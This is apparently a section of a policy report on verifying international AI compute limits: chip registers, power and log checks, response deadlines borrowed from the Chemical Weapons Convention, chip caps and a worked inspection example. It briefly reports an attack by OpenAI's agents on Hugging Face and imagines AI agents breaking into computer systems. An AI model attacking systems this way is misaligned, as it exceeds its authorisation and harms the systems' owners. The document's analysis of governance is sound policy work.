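One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Each member would have 120 days to register every group of connected AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025), and would update the register at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections. Members would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Before starting a training run, the computation that produces a model, they would have to report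 it if it would use more than 10^22 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The report would include the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned.

How large an anomaly must be to matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four set a limit on training runs, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the other four leave the limit unspecified.

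### Four kinds of anomaly

| Anomaly | Evidence that would reveal it | Two innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought but not located | Production and sales records that exceed the register | The chips are in storage until a new data centre opens; the buyer resold them in lots too small to register |
| Power use above the declared workload | Electricity meters on the servers | The software uses the chips inefficiently; the chips repeat calculations to save time |
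| Logs that do not add up | A rerun of a declared workload that gives a different result; records of data entering or leaving that the logs omit | The chips rounded numbers differently; the operator deleted customers' data under a privacy promise |
| An undeclared site | Satellite images of cooling equipment, utility records, or a whistleblower | The building is a cryptocurrency mine; it is a hospital or cold store that uses a lot of power day and night |

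Many chips would be unlocated when an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch had identified the sites of 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large facilities. An inspectorate that treated every missing chip as suspicious would have the same problem as the OPCW has with chemical trade figures, where most of the larger transfers show a discrepancy.

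A spot check could narrow the list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests asking buyers to return chips at short notice, which a buyer who had secretly passed them on could not do. The paper classes this method as new and relatively invasive. Its proposals are for American export controls, but it says they could also be used to test methods for a later international agreement.

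Power use is harder to interpret, because no meter shows how many useful operations a chip has performed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the task and the software. One of their methods is to count the hours for which the chips were active and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

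hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares 9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at its peak. If inspectors assume 50% efficiency, the declared work accounts for about 5.1 million chip-hours, which leaves 2.1 million unexplained. At the same efficiency, those hours would be enough for a secret training run of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times the limit in the MIRI draft. But if the operator's software achieved only 35%, the declared work would have taken all 7.2 million chip-hours.

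Inspectors cannot simply assume lower efficiency, because a cheat with better software could then use the spare hours. Baker and colleagues accept that honest operators may therefore be unable to account for all their compute. They suggest basing the assumed efficiency on what operators achieve in practice, and helping honest operators reach it. An operator could also explain the gap by letting inspectors rerun part of the work and measure the software's efficiency. Like the water-treatment figures in the chlorine example, this would give the other side a number to check.

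Repeated calculations can cause a similar gap. During training, chips often recalculate an intermediate result because fetching it from memory would take longer. They therefore perform more operations and use more electricity than the model strictly requires.

Logs are easier to check if inspectors have an independent record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster as evidence of what the chips did, though it does not try to find undeclared chips. Inspectors could then rerun some of the work and compare the results. The results can differ even if the operator is honest, because the order in which chips add rounded numbers affects the total. Some models also process a query differently depending on which other queries are in its batch. Baker and colleagues think operators could remove most of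 these differences by using whole-number arithmetic and rerunning entire batches.

They also cite studies that found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in the example would probably have none in a month, so faulty memory would be a poor explanation for a state to give for frequent mismatches.

Larger undeclared sites are easier to see. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd beside a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other building with air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot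 be ruled out if a state deliberately hides it.

Electricity records would produce many false leads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Most of these leads would be easy to clear up, since the owner of a mine could show a visitor the machines. A military data centre would be harder to clear if its owner said it contained no AI chips and refused to let anyone look.

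### What the proposals do about an anomaly

Early work focused on detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, for the ideas of tracking every chip from the factory and rerunning declared work. Later proposals adopted both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), adds that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet.

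Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared provide for challenge inspections, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. One of the six, a 2025 study by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also proposes a register of chip locations, power monitoring and interviews with staff. The comparison has no category for asking a state to explain itself. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only technical measures and leave open what should trigger a response and how states should settle disputes.

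Several proposals cite the OPCW as a model and borrow its inspections but not its clarification procedure. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, suggests inspections that a state could request at short notice if it suspects a violation, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, praises the OPCW's declarations, audits and inspections, and proposes a similar system for compute. Its measures include usage logs, audits of large data centres and challenge inspections of suspect sites, but no round of questions before a challenge inspection.

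These proposals are too optimistic about the precedent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) counts the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections among the powers that "played crucial roles" in making such agreements effective. No state had requested one by 2025, so any effect must have come from deterrence, and deterrence did not stop Syria from keeping undeclared weapons. Negotiators who copied only challenge inspections would be relying on the step that governments have been least willing to take.

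Baker and colleagues give more thought to inconclusive evidence. They describe five responses, each harsher than the last:

1. The inspectors ask for clarification.
2. They investigate the suspect site or organisation more closely, for example by checking more of its chips or interviewing more staff.
3. They use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, and may eventually read the operator's code.
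4. In extreme cases, they demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips while they investigate.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, so that a state cannot build up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

Baker and colleagues give clarification only two sentences, and set no deadline for an answer or standard for judging one. They draw on the permanent commissions where parties to arms control treaties discuss ambiguities, rather than on Article IX. A standing commission has the advantage that questions there are routine, whereas a note under Article IX often comes across as an accusation. They also suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and presume that the state is hiding something. Article IX makes silence a breach but attaches no such presumption to it.

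Scher and colleagues' proposal is the closest to a treaty text. It models challenge inspections on Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex. Under Article X of the draft, any member can request an inspection. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, then decides whether to seek more information, propose an inspection or take no action. If it calls for an inspection, the host must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can face at most 20 inspections a year.

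The deadline for access is much stricter than in the chemical convention, which lets a state delay access to a site for up to 108 hours after inspectors land. A stricter deadline makes sense for chips, since a day is probably too short to clear a large data centre but long enough to erase its logs. The approval rule is much weaker because both Council members must consent to every inspection, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Under the chemical convention, neither side in a dispute can vote, and the inspection goes ahead by default.

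The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions by the Council, which could include formal requests for information. If so, the United States would need China's agreement to question China. Article X also sets no deadline for the reply. The draft partly makes up for these weaknesses by giving both countries all the data that the coalition's technical body collects and letting each run its own verification.

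It also gives the owners of declared chips a strong reason to explain themselves. If the technical body cannot be sure that the chips are not doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. An operator with 2.1 million unexplained chip-hours could therefore lose far more by giving a vague answer than a state does under Article IX. This works only for chips that inspectors already know about. Inspecting an undeclared site would still depend on the Council's consent.

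### Duties to answer that already exist

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Its AI Office can also evaluate the models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Commission used the power within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that the Commission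 was using its new powers for the first time. Some requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The requests followed a summer of security incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The Commission did not name the companies that had received requests, but a spokesperson said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents (Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)).

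According to Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. The Commission therefore decides whether an answer is sufficient, whereas paragraph 2 of Article IX gives no one clear authority to do so.

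| | Article IX, paragraph 2 | EU information request | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Any State Party | The European Commission | Either government |
| Who must answer | The state whose compliance is in doubt | A company that provides a general-purpose model | No duty announced |
| Deadline | 10 days | Set in each request | None announced |
| Who judges the answer | Not specified | The Commission | Not specified |
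| Consequence of a bad answer | None in Article IX | Fines, or an evaluation of the model | None announced |

The European power works because the Commission is a regulator and the companies want to sell in its market. States would not accept such a relationship with one another, and the Commission cannot use the power to ask the American or Chinese government about a military data centre. But the Commission could use it to get information that European governments would need to answer another state's questions about companies in Europe. Under a treaty, each member would need a similar power at home, just as National Authorities ask chemical companies for missing figures before replying to the OPCW.

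The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next meeting planned for November. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

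The AI incident channel planned by the United States and China would serve a different purpose from a clarification procedure. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). An undeclared data centre or a gap in a power record harms nobody at the time, so it might never count as an incident. The two countries have not declared any compute to each other, so neither has a figure to question. Still, nothing they announced prevents either from using the channel to ask about a suspicious site, and a private question there would attract less attention than a diplomatic note.

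Triolo thought both governments would first need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, a duty to explain anomalies is some way off, because the two countries would first have to exchange lists of their data centres.

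## Setting deadlines and escalation steps for AI compute anomalies

Among the published proposals, the MIRI draft treaty comes closest to Article IX. Its inspection article sets no deadline for answering questions, but its disputes article does. Any member can question another about an ambiguous situation, and the member asked must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If that fails, the asking member can turn to the Executive Council, which may have the coalition's technical body gather documents. The United States could question China this way without China's consent.

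Scher and colleagues based their deadline on the one in Article IX but halved it from ten days to five. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, an online version of the text, says this is because digital developments spread quickly, and that even five days may be too long. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), only requires states in a dispute to consult and sets no time limit. Neither dispute article defines what counts as a sufficient answer or requires anyone to preserve records while a question is open.

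The five-step procedure below illustrates how an agreement could fill those gaps. It is not a published proposal, and negotiators could reasonably choose other numbers.

### What a data centre can compute in ten days

Take a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Suppose it achieves 40% of that in practice:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second

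That comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in ten days and 2 × 10^26 in 60. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, so this data centre could do that much computing in six days. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers now get better models from less computing. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The data centre could match either within a day and a half.

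American regulators have already considered how quickly companies should answer questions about such sites. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring quarterly reports on large training runs and on the location and total computing power of clusters (Federal Register, 2024). The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations a second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips would just reach it.

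The reporting rule that BIS proposed would have given companies 30 days to answer the agency's first questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, lists 14 days for correcting an incomplete answer and seven for replying to clarifying questions. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked for 60 days to answer follow-up questions. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

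| Time to answer | Where the figure comes from | FLOP the data centre could perform meanwhile | Equivalent in GPT-4 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | MIRI draft, acknowledgement | 5 × 10^24 | 0.3 |
| 5 days | MIRI draft, clarification | 1.7 × 10^25 | 0.9 |
| 7 days | US proposal, clarifying questions | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 |
| 10 days | Article IX, first answer | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | US proposal, first questions | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5 |
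| 60 days | Article IX, before a special session of the Conference; also CCIA's request | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10 |

An agreement that copied Article IX's deadlines would let a suspect finish a GPT-4-sized run before its first answer was due, and ten such runs before the 60 days ended. Whether this matters depends on the agreement's limit for a single run. The next table shows how long data centres of different sizes would take to reach each limit, again at 40% of peak speed.

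| Data centre | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

The ten-day and 60-day periods would be short enough even for the largest of these sites if the limit were 10^27 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a ten-day period is too long for any site with more than about 2,900 chips. Better software or faster chips would let sites reach either limit sooner.

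The reporting interval matters as much as the deadline. If sites report monthly, a run that starts the day after a report can continue for about 30 days before anyone can see a discrepancy, which is long enough for the 100,000 chips to perform 10^26 FLOP. Shortening the deadline from ten days to five does little to prevent this.

### Preserving records and capping the chips

Article IX does not oblige a state to preserve evidence while it answers a clarification request, and exit monitoring begins only with a challenge inspection. This gap is often tolerable for chemicals, since inspectors in Syria found traces of undeclared agents years later. But chips look the same whatever they have computed, and an operator can erase logs in minutes.

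Operators should therefore have to preserve records from the moment they receive a query. That would still be too late to protect records from the month in question, so operators would also need a standing duty to keep basic records for, say, a year. These would include power readings, a list of jobs, the volume of traffic between chips, and a fingerprint of each saved copy of a model (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes usage logs that cloud companies link to verified customers, which would help an operator explain whose work the chips were doing.

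Good records make a slow answer less harmful because experts can use them to reconstruct a training run afterwards. But stopping the run requires a temporary cap on the chips, and once the run finishes, its owner can copy and hide the model file.

The strictest cap is to switch the chips off, which the MIRI draft requires when inspectors cannot verify their use. The same draft would let the technical body slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires far more traffic between chips than running a finished one, so a company under this cap could keep serving its customers. The cap may not limit training for long. Baker and colleagues note that training spread over many small clusters, which has to cope with slow connections anyway, is increasingly successful.

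Suppose a cap holds the data centre to a tenth of its usual rate. It could then perform 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in ten days and 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, enough for one GPT-4-sized run instead of ten. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, the cap would make Article IX's time limits tolerable.

A cap can be expensive for an operator that has done nothing wrong. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 100,000 chips cost about $3 billion. If the chips last five years, leaving them idle for ten days wastes about $17 million of that, not counting lost customers. An agreement should therefore require preservation as soon as a query arrives, and a cap only if the answer is late or inadequate.

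### Five steps and their defaults

The illustration assumes monthly reports, a limit of 10^26 FLOP on a single training run, and a council modelled on the OPCW's. The deadlines are for a site with 100,000 chips.

| Step | Who starts it | Deadline | Sufficient answer | If none comes | What the operator preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical query | The secretariat, when a site's unexplained work over 12 months passes 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | Figures that bring the total back below 10^25, with records the secretariat can check | The cap starts and the secretariat informs all members | Logs, power and traffic records, saved copies of models |
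| Bilateral request | Any member, without evidence | 5 days | The same figures, plus who used the chips and for what | The cap starts or continues | The same, plus any record the request names |
| Council request | Any member, without a vote | 7 days, including 5 for the answer | As for a bilateral request; all members receive the answer | The expert review starts | The same |
| Expert review | Starts automatically if the asking state rejects the answer, unless three quarters of the council object | 14 days | Reruns of sample jobs match the records | The operator switches the disputed chips off | Sealed copies of all records, kept on site |
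| Inspection | Any member, at any time, unless three quarters of the council object within 12 hours | Access in 24 hours; at most 84 hours on site | Inspectors can count the chips, and the host shows what any shielded ones do | The council presumes a violation | Chips, cables and storage drives, all left in place |

The three-day deadline for answering a technical query is meant to keep a site from performing more than a tenth of the limit, or 10^25 FLOP, before a cap begins. A site with 100,000 chips would take 2.9 days to perform that much computation. A site with 50,000 chips could have six days to answer, and any site with fewer than 29,000 could have the ten days allowed by Article IX. A site with a million chips would have only seven hours, which is too short to write a serious answer, so its cap would have to start with the query.

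Later deadlines can be longer because the cap is already in place. The steps up to the end of the expert review take 29 days, and an uncapped site could reach the limit of 10^26 FLOP in that time. If the cap starts after the first three days, the site performs about 2 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 29 days.

Companies hold most of the information, so they would need a shorter deadline than their governments. American rules for chemicals work this way. When another state uses Article IX to question the United States, a company has five working days to supply information to BIS. Five working days usually take up a calendar week, which leaves the government about three of its ten days to write a reply. If a government had only five days in total, the company would have to hand over its records within a day or two, which is realistic only if it has already prepared them for the technical query.

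The MIRI draft specifies access within 24 hours. The chemical timetable is too slow for AI compute anomalies, because an inspection can end as late as 192 hours after the team lands, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006). In that time, 100,000 uncapped chips would perform almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The trigger covers 12 months because a monthly trigger would be easy to exploit. A state that kept its unexplained work just under 10^25 FLOP every month could reach the limit in less than a year without receiving a query.

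### Sixty queries a year

If 500 sites report every month and the secretariat flags 1% of the reports, it sends 60 queries a year:

500 sites × 12 reports × 1% = 60

If AI compute anomalies led to 60 queries a year and each took an analyst two weeks, about three full-time analysts could handle them. The OPCW's Executive Council handled three clarification requests in 2025 and one in early 2026. The AI queries would have to come from the secretariat as routine correspondence, like the OPCW's letters about transfer discrepancies, because 60 diplomatic notes a year would look like accusations.

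Most flags would be false. Suppose one of the 500 sites is cheating and the check flags half of its monthly reports. Over a year, the secretariat would flag that site about six times and honest sites about 60 times in total. Any one flag would then have about a 1 in 11 chance of pointing to the cheating site. This is the main reason not to impose a cap based on a flag alone.

Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag. If false alarms were random, only about three honest sites would receive two or more in a year, while the cheating site almost certainly would. In practice, false alarms would not be random, because a site with inefficient software would trigger a flag every month until the secretariat measured its real efficiency and corrected the assumption.

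The number of queries depends heavily on the assumed discrepancy rate and number of sites. If AI sites had the discrepancy rate found in the chemical trade, where 71% of the larger transfers did not match, the secretariat would send 4,260 queries a year. The number of sites is just as uncertain. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to meet its 2024 thresholds, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Even if each ran several data centres, they would have far fewer than 500 sites in total, though this estimate covers only American companies. A threshold of 16 H100s, as in the MIRI draft, could cover many thousands of sites. With 10,000 sites, the same 1% rate would produce 1,200 queries a year.

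### One anomaly from query to inspection

Suppose State B has a data centre with 100,000 chips. On 1 April its operator reports 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP of work for March. Meters show the chips were active for 72 million chip-hours, nearly the whole month. At 40% efficiency, the declared work would take 50 million chip-hours, leaving 22 million unexplained. At the same efficiency, the chips could have performed another 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the unexplained hours.

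The secretariat sends the operator a technical query on 2 April, and from then on the operator may not delete anything. On 5 April the operator replies that one customer's software was slow and that the site's real efficiency was 32%. The secretariat reruns some of the work, gets the same figure and accepts it. The gap falls to 9.5 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the standard 40% efficiency. The operator says that these hours belonged to a customer whose logs it had deleted under a privacy agreement. Because the total is still above 10^25 FLOP, a cap takes effect on 13,000 chips, the number that would account for the missing hours. The rest of the site continues as usual.

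**The bilateral request.** On 6 April, State A asks State B who the customer was and what the chips were doing. On 11 April, B replies that the customer was its armed forces but does not say what the chips were doing, on the grounds that the work is secret. B also sends A eight questions about data centres in A.

A takes its request to the council on 12 April, and B has until 18 April to answer. B now says that the armed forces were forecasting the weather. This is a better answer because others can test it. Conventional weather models mostly need high-precision numbers, whereas developers train AI models mainly with low-precision ones.

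A rejects the answer on 19 April. Fewer than three quarters of the council object, so the expert review starts the next day. The customer's logs are gone, but the operator still has the basic records it must keep for a year. According to these, the 13,000 chips used low-precision arithmetic and exchanged data continuously for most of March. The experts report on 4 May that the records are consistent with a training run but not with a conventional forecast, though they cannot tell what the model was for.

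A requests an inspection on 5 May, and inspectors enter the next day. The armed forces cover their screens and keep the model on their own computers, but agree to rerun a short stretch of the training between two saved copies of the model. Inspectors compare the result with the fingerprints in the records, and it matches. The armed forces had trained an AI model to forecast the weather, using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

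B therefore stayed well below the limit of 10^26 but broke its duty to declare the run. Its explanation about the weather was true but left out the most important fact. A fair outcome would be a corrected declaration and closer monitoring of the 13,000 chips.

The case took 34 days from query to inspection. In that time, the cap limited the 13,000 chips to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, when they could otherwise have performed 1.5 × 10^25. The cap also reduced B's incentive to delay, since its armed forces lost most of the use of the chips for each extra day. Russia and Sudan had no such incentive to respond quickly when they answered requests under Article IX.

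The example is easier to resolve than many real cases would be, because B had declared the site and kept its basic records. If B had destroyed the records, the review would have ended with the chips switched off and no one knowing what they had been used for.

### Trade secrets and model weights

A company might reasonably object that inspectors could steal its product. An inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would have the model itself, whereas a chemical inspector who learned a formula would still need a plant, equipment and staff to use it.

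Most of the steps do not require anyone to see the weights, because the dispute is about how many operations the chips performed. The managed-access rules for challenge inspections already let a host shield equipment if it resolves the doubt another way. In the example, a rerun on the armed forces' own computers resolved it. The weak point is that inspectors must trust the computer that does the rerun, and the host must trust the device that checks it.

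*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. A small sample can be enough. If someone had tampered with 5% of the racks, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

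The MIRI draft would also let military and other sensitive sites rely more on automatic monitoring and less on foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair. Such differences could also push prohibited work into the sites with the lightest physical checks.

### Counter-questions, blocking votes and retaliation

Russia answered the questions about Navalny's poisoning with questions of its own, and made its answers depend on the replies. An agreement could prevent this by treating each counter-question as a separate request with its own deadline, and never letting it suspend the original deadline. In the example, A would have had five days to answer any of B's eight questions that concerned compute, and B's cap would have stayed in place regardless. B could still cause confusion by publishing hundreds of pages, but a numerical test for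 a sufficient answer makes this less useful, because the secretariat only has to check whether the unexplained total has fallen.

Under Article IX, allies of an accused state have their best chance to block the procedure when the Executive Council votes on whether to set up a group of experts, which needs 28 of 41 votes. In the illustration, the review instead goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object, and neither disputing state may vote. Governments that abstain to avoid taking sides therefore help the review go ahead.

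This rule would not suit the two-member council of the MIRI draft. In a dispute between the United States and China, neither could vote, so nobody could stop an inspection, and both would probably refuse to sign. The draft's consensus rule has the opposite problem, because it lets each country protect its own sites from inspection. A neutral panel of technical experts that could stop only abusive requests might be a workable compromise, though it would resemble the panel that most delegations rejected in the chemical negotiations.

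Retaliation is harder to rule out. B could respond to A's request by questioning every large data centre in A. If the questions were genuine, this would do little harm, because A's sites already report every month and most answers would be on file. Inspections are more disruptive. The MIRI draft limits how many each state can receive in a year, but a friendly state could use up B's quota with harmless requests to shield B from other inspections. Counting only inspections requested by states outside B's alliance would help, but the members would then have to agree on who B's allies were.

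### Evidence from intelligence agencies

At a declared site, a technical query is based on the operator's own figures, so no government has to reveal a source. This would remove one of the main reasons states avoided the formal steps of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The secretariat can also send the query, so no government has to accuse a trading partner.

Undeclared sites send no monthly reports, and the evidence about them may come from an intercepted message or an informant. A state with such evidence could make a bilateral request without disclosing it, but the request itself would warn the suspected state. It would be better to request an inspection first and explain the evidence only to the inspectors.

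Some evidence could come from less sensitive sources. Baker and colleagues suggest using information from the companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment, and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. The MIRI draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and its members would promise not to deliberately hide their sites from one another's satellites.

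A state with secret evidence might still prefer to accuse in public and share nothing, as the United States did over Sudan. To discourage this, an agreement could let any state submit evidence to the secretariat confidentially. Scher and colleagues point to the intelligence-sharing rule that nobody may pass on information without the consent of the agency that supplied it. Chinese or American agencies probably would not trust an international body to follow that rule, particularly when the draft gives both countries everything the technical body collects.

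### A weapons ban and a limit on a general-purpose technology

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons that almost no government publicly defends, and its routine checks leave nearly all of the chemical industry free to make what it likes. A limit on training runs would restrict the AI industry's main product, and many of the people complying with it would think it mistaken. States would therefore have more reason to cheat, and other countries would have less reason to be shocked by it.

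Chlorine and AI chips both have mostly lawful uses, so an outsider who finds them learns little until the owner explains what they are for and the quantities match that explanation. The requirement in Chemical Weapons Convention practice to supply sufficient information and explain how it resolves the doubt therefore carries over well to compute. It may work better there, since a limit on FLOP depends on a quantity rather than the user's intentions.

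However, the same compute limit would allow more capable models as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained at their threshold by the time an agreement took effect would be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained at that scale today. An anomaly of 10^25 FLOP would become more serious every year, so the members would have to keep lowering the trigger, which would increase the number of false alarms. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not have this problem, because a tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was when the convention took effect in 1997.

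The calculations also do not cover everything an AI system does after training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that existing models are not doing dangerous work. A state could truthfully account for every chip-hour as "running existing models" while those models were designing better ones, and a procedure based on unexplained FLOP would not trigger a query.

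It can also be unclear which state must answer when a data centre in one country rents its chips to customers in another. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to such chips overseas, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The host state should have to answer, because it can order the operator to hand over the records. It would need to require foreign customers to accept this disclosure in their contracts.

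For now the larger obstacle is political. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In November 2026 he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither government included the agreement in its written statements. A procedure like the one illustrated would require much more of both governments, beginning with a list of their data centres.
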